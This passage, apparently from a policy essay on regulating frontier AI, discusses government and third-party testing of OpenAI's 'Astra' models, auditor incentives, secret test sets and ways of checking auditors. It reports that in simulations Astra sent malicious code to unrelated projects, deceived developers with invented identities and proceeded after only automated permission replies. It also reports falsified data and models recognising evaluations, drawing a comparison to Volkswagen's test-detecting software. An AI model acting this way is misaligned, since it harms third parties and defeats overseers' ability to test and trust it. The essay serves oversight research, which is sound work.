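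AISI based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. Astra did much the same in the simulation, submitting malicious code to projects unrelated to the exercise, inventing identities to deceive their developers, and sometimes making useful contributions first to win their trust. OpenAI's system card reports this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automated.

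AISI published its own account on 28 September. Citing that account, Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The system card's figure for Astra is lower, at 60 in 499, or 12%. The two documents may be based on different versions of the test or different definitions of an attack. A regulator with a limit of 20% would have passed Astra on the system card's figure and failed it on AISI's, so a legal limit would have to specify the test in detail.

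It is also somewhat unclear what the result means, because Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly pointed out signs that it was. If it attacked only when it was sure that nothing was real, the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI noted that in earlier incidents, other models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before they exceeded their permitted limits. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

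OpenAI included AISI's findings in the system card and released the model the same day. AISI had tested Astra without the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so the release wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the findings weren't binding, and OpenAI alone decided whether the filters were good enough.

AISI learned more about GPT-6 Astra's abilities after its release. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. On one of AISI's earlier simulated networks, GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step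 attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Zero Energy had defects that made it easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a router error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI nevertheless regards its results as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve them. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, so it knew of the danger before AISI's result. But that result came three months after the release, and a regulator that relied on AISI's earlier forecast would have underestimated the model.

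### Staff and time

A typical Astra run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, but building the test took five months and cost more. A regulator therefore can't wait until a developer announces a launch to start building one. It has to guess a year ahead what models will be able to do, and AISI underestimated this.

Outside testers often get very little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could read its written reasoning for only two of them. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning contained references to the possibility that it was under evaluation in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour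 weren't substantial evidence about the model either way.

More time can reverse a finding. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's testing body, looked for security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the center found two but at first thought them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, its staff combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent and got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. A tester with a three-day deadline might have stopped at the first conclusion. The center had early access, but it did this testing on the released product.

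A shortage of reviewers could limit a regulator more than a shortage of money. Suppose eight developers each release four frontier models a year, and each model needs a safety case for four kinds of risk. At four person-months each, reading the 128 safety cases would take about 43 people working full-time for a year, not counting any testing. Auditing the 32 models at level 2 would cost at least $32 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, which companies of this size could easily afford. But the companies also want to hire the people who can do this work. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI.

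Reviewers could save time by starting before the model is finished. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodically examining things that change slowly, such as governance, and saving the quick reviews for new releases and serious incidents. The 30-day review that Hassabis proposes would be much more useful if the reviewers already knew the company, had tested an earlier version of the model, and needed only to check what had changed.

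A regulator that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities also takes on some of the risk. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge.

### Who pays the auditor

If a regulator can't hire enough testers, it can require developers to use private auditors. The developer then usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that finds too many faults may lose the client.

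An experiment in pollution control shows that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and those plants went on to pollute less.

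A regulator could copy this arrangement almost exactly. Developers would pay into a pool, the regulator would assign the auditors, and a second team would redo some of the work. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions twice and get roughly the same answer, whereas two honest teams might disagree about whether the same AI system is safe. The second team would be most useful for checking facts, such as whether the developer ran the tests it reported.

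Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At level 2, auditors would need other sources of income, and from level 3 up, someone other than the company would have to pay them. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from those who did poor work. Anthropic's draft bill, with its self-certified evaluators, offers less protection.

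### Volkswagen and the published test

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn. During a test, the software switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The test was easy to detect because it was public and followed a fixed pattern.

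Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions in 2013 by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014. Volkswagen then offered other explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval from its next year's models. The regulators needed both independent evidence and the power to withhold an approval that the company wanted.

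An AI developer could cheat in the same way, by having its system treat a regulator's account differently from everyone else's. A model that recognises tests might also behave better during them without anybody at the company intending it. The remedy would be to observe the model, as in a road test, under conditions it can't distinguish from real use.

OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to AI models, replayed them up to the last step, and let the model Astra finish them in a simulated workspace. Astra took seriously unwanted actions, such as using a password without authorisation, in 34 of the tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation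 in 9.6% of the tasks. A regulator could run the same test on a random sample of customers' requests, once the developer had removed anything private. This would check how the model usually behaves, but the sample would rarely include an attacker's requests.

Secret tests make cheating harder, but outsiders can't criticise them, and a developer that fails one may reasonably ask to see it, particularly in court. A developer that runs the model on its own computers could also read the questions as they arrive, so a test may stay secret only until its first use unless the regulator runs the model on hardware the developer can't monitor.

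Secrecy matters more for some tests than for others. If a developer trains Model 2 on a published hacking test, the model will probably score higher and look more dangerous. But if the developer trains it on a published list of requests to refuse, the model will look safer than it is. For this reason, in one of its tests of Astra's refusals, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used in training.

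The regulator could publish its method and some sample questions, keep the rest secret, and release them after use. It could also compare a model's results on the two sets. If Model 2's safeguards stop 98 of 100 published attacks but only 75 of 100 secret ones of the same kind, the regulator should rely on the lower figure and ask how the developer got the higher one.

### Testing the auditors

Planting faults in a safety case is the surest way to test whether auditors catch them. With the developer's agreement, an oversight body could make 20 alterations before the auditors see the case, such as leaving out a failed test, swapping the tested model for an earlier version, changing the date of a limit, or describing a filter as running when it was off for a tenth of the traffic. If the auditors found all 20, the regulator could be 95% confident that they catch at least 86% of faults like these.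 If they found only 10, the regulator would have little reason to rely on their approval.

Real faults give some information too, if two teams audit the same system without consulting each other. Say one team finds $n_1$ faults and the other $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same. Biologists use these numbers to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and the estimate of the total is

$$\frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

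If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. This estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Two teams with the same training will tend to overlook the same faults, in which case more than 4 remain.

Neither method covers dangers nobody has imagined, since an oversight body can plant only the faults it can think of. For those, the regulator would have to compare what auditors approved with what later went wrong. If serious incidents mostly involved risks the auditors had flagged, or models they had never examined, the checks would be working. If the incidents came from approved models and from causes no auditor had mentioned, adding more auditors of the same kind would not help much.
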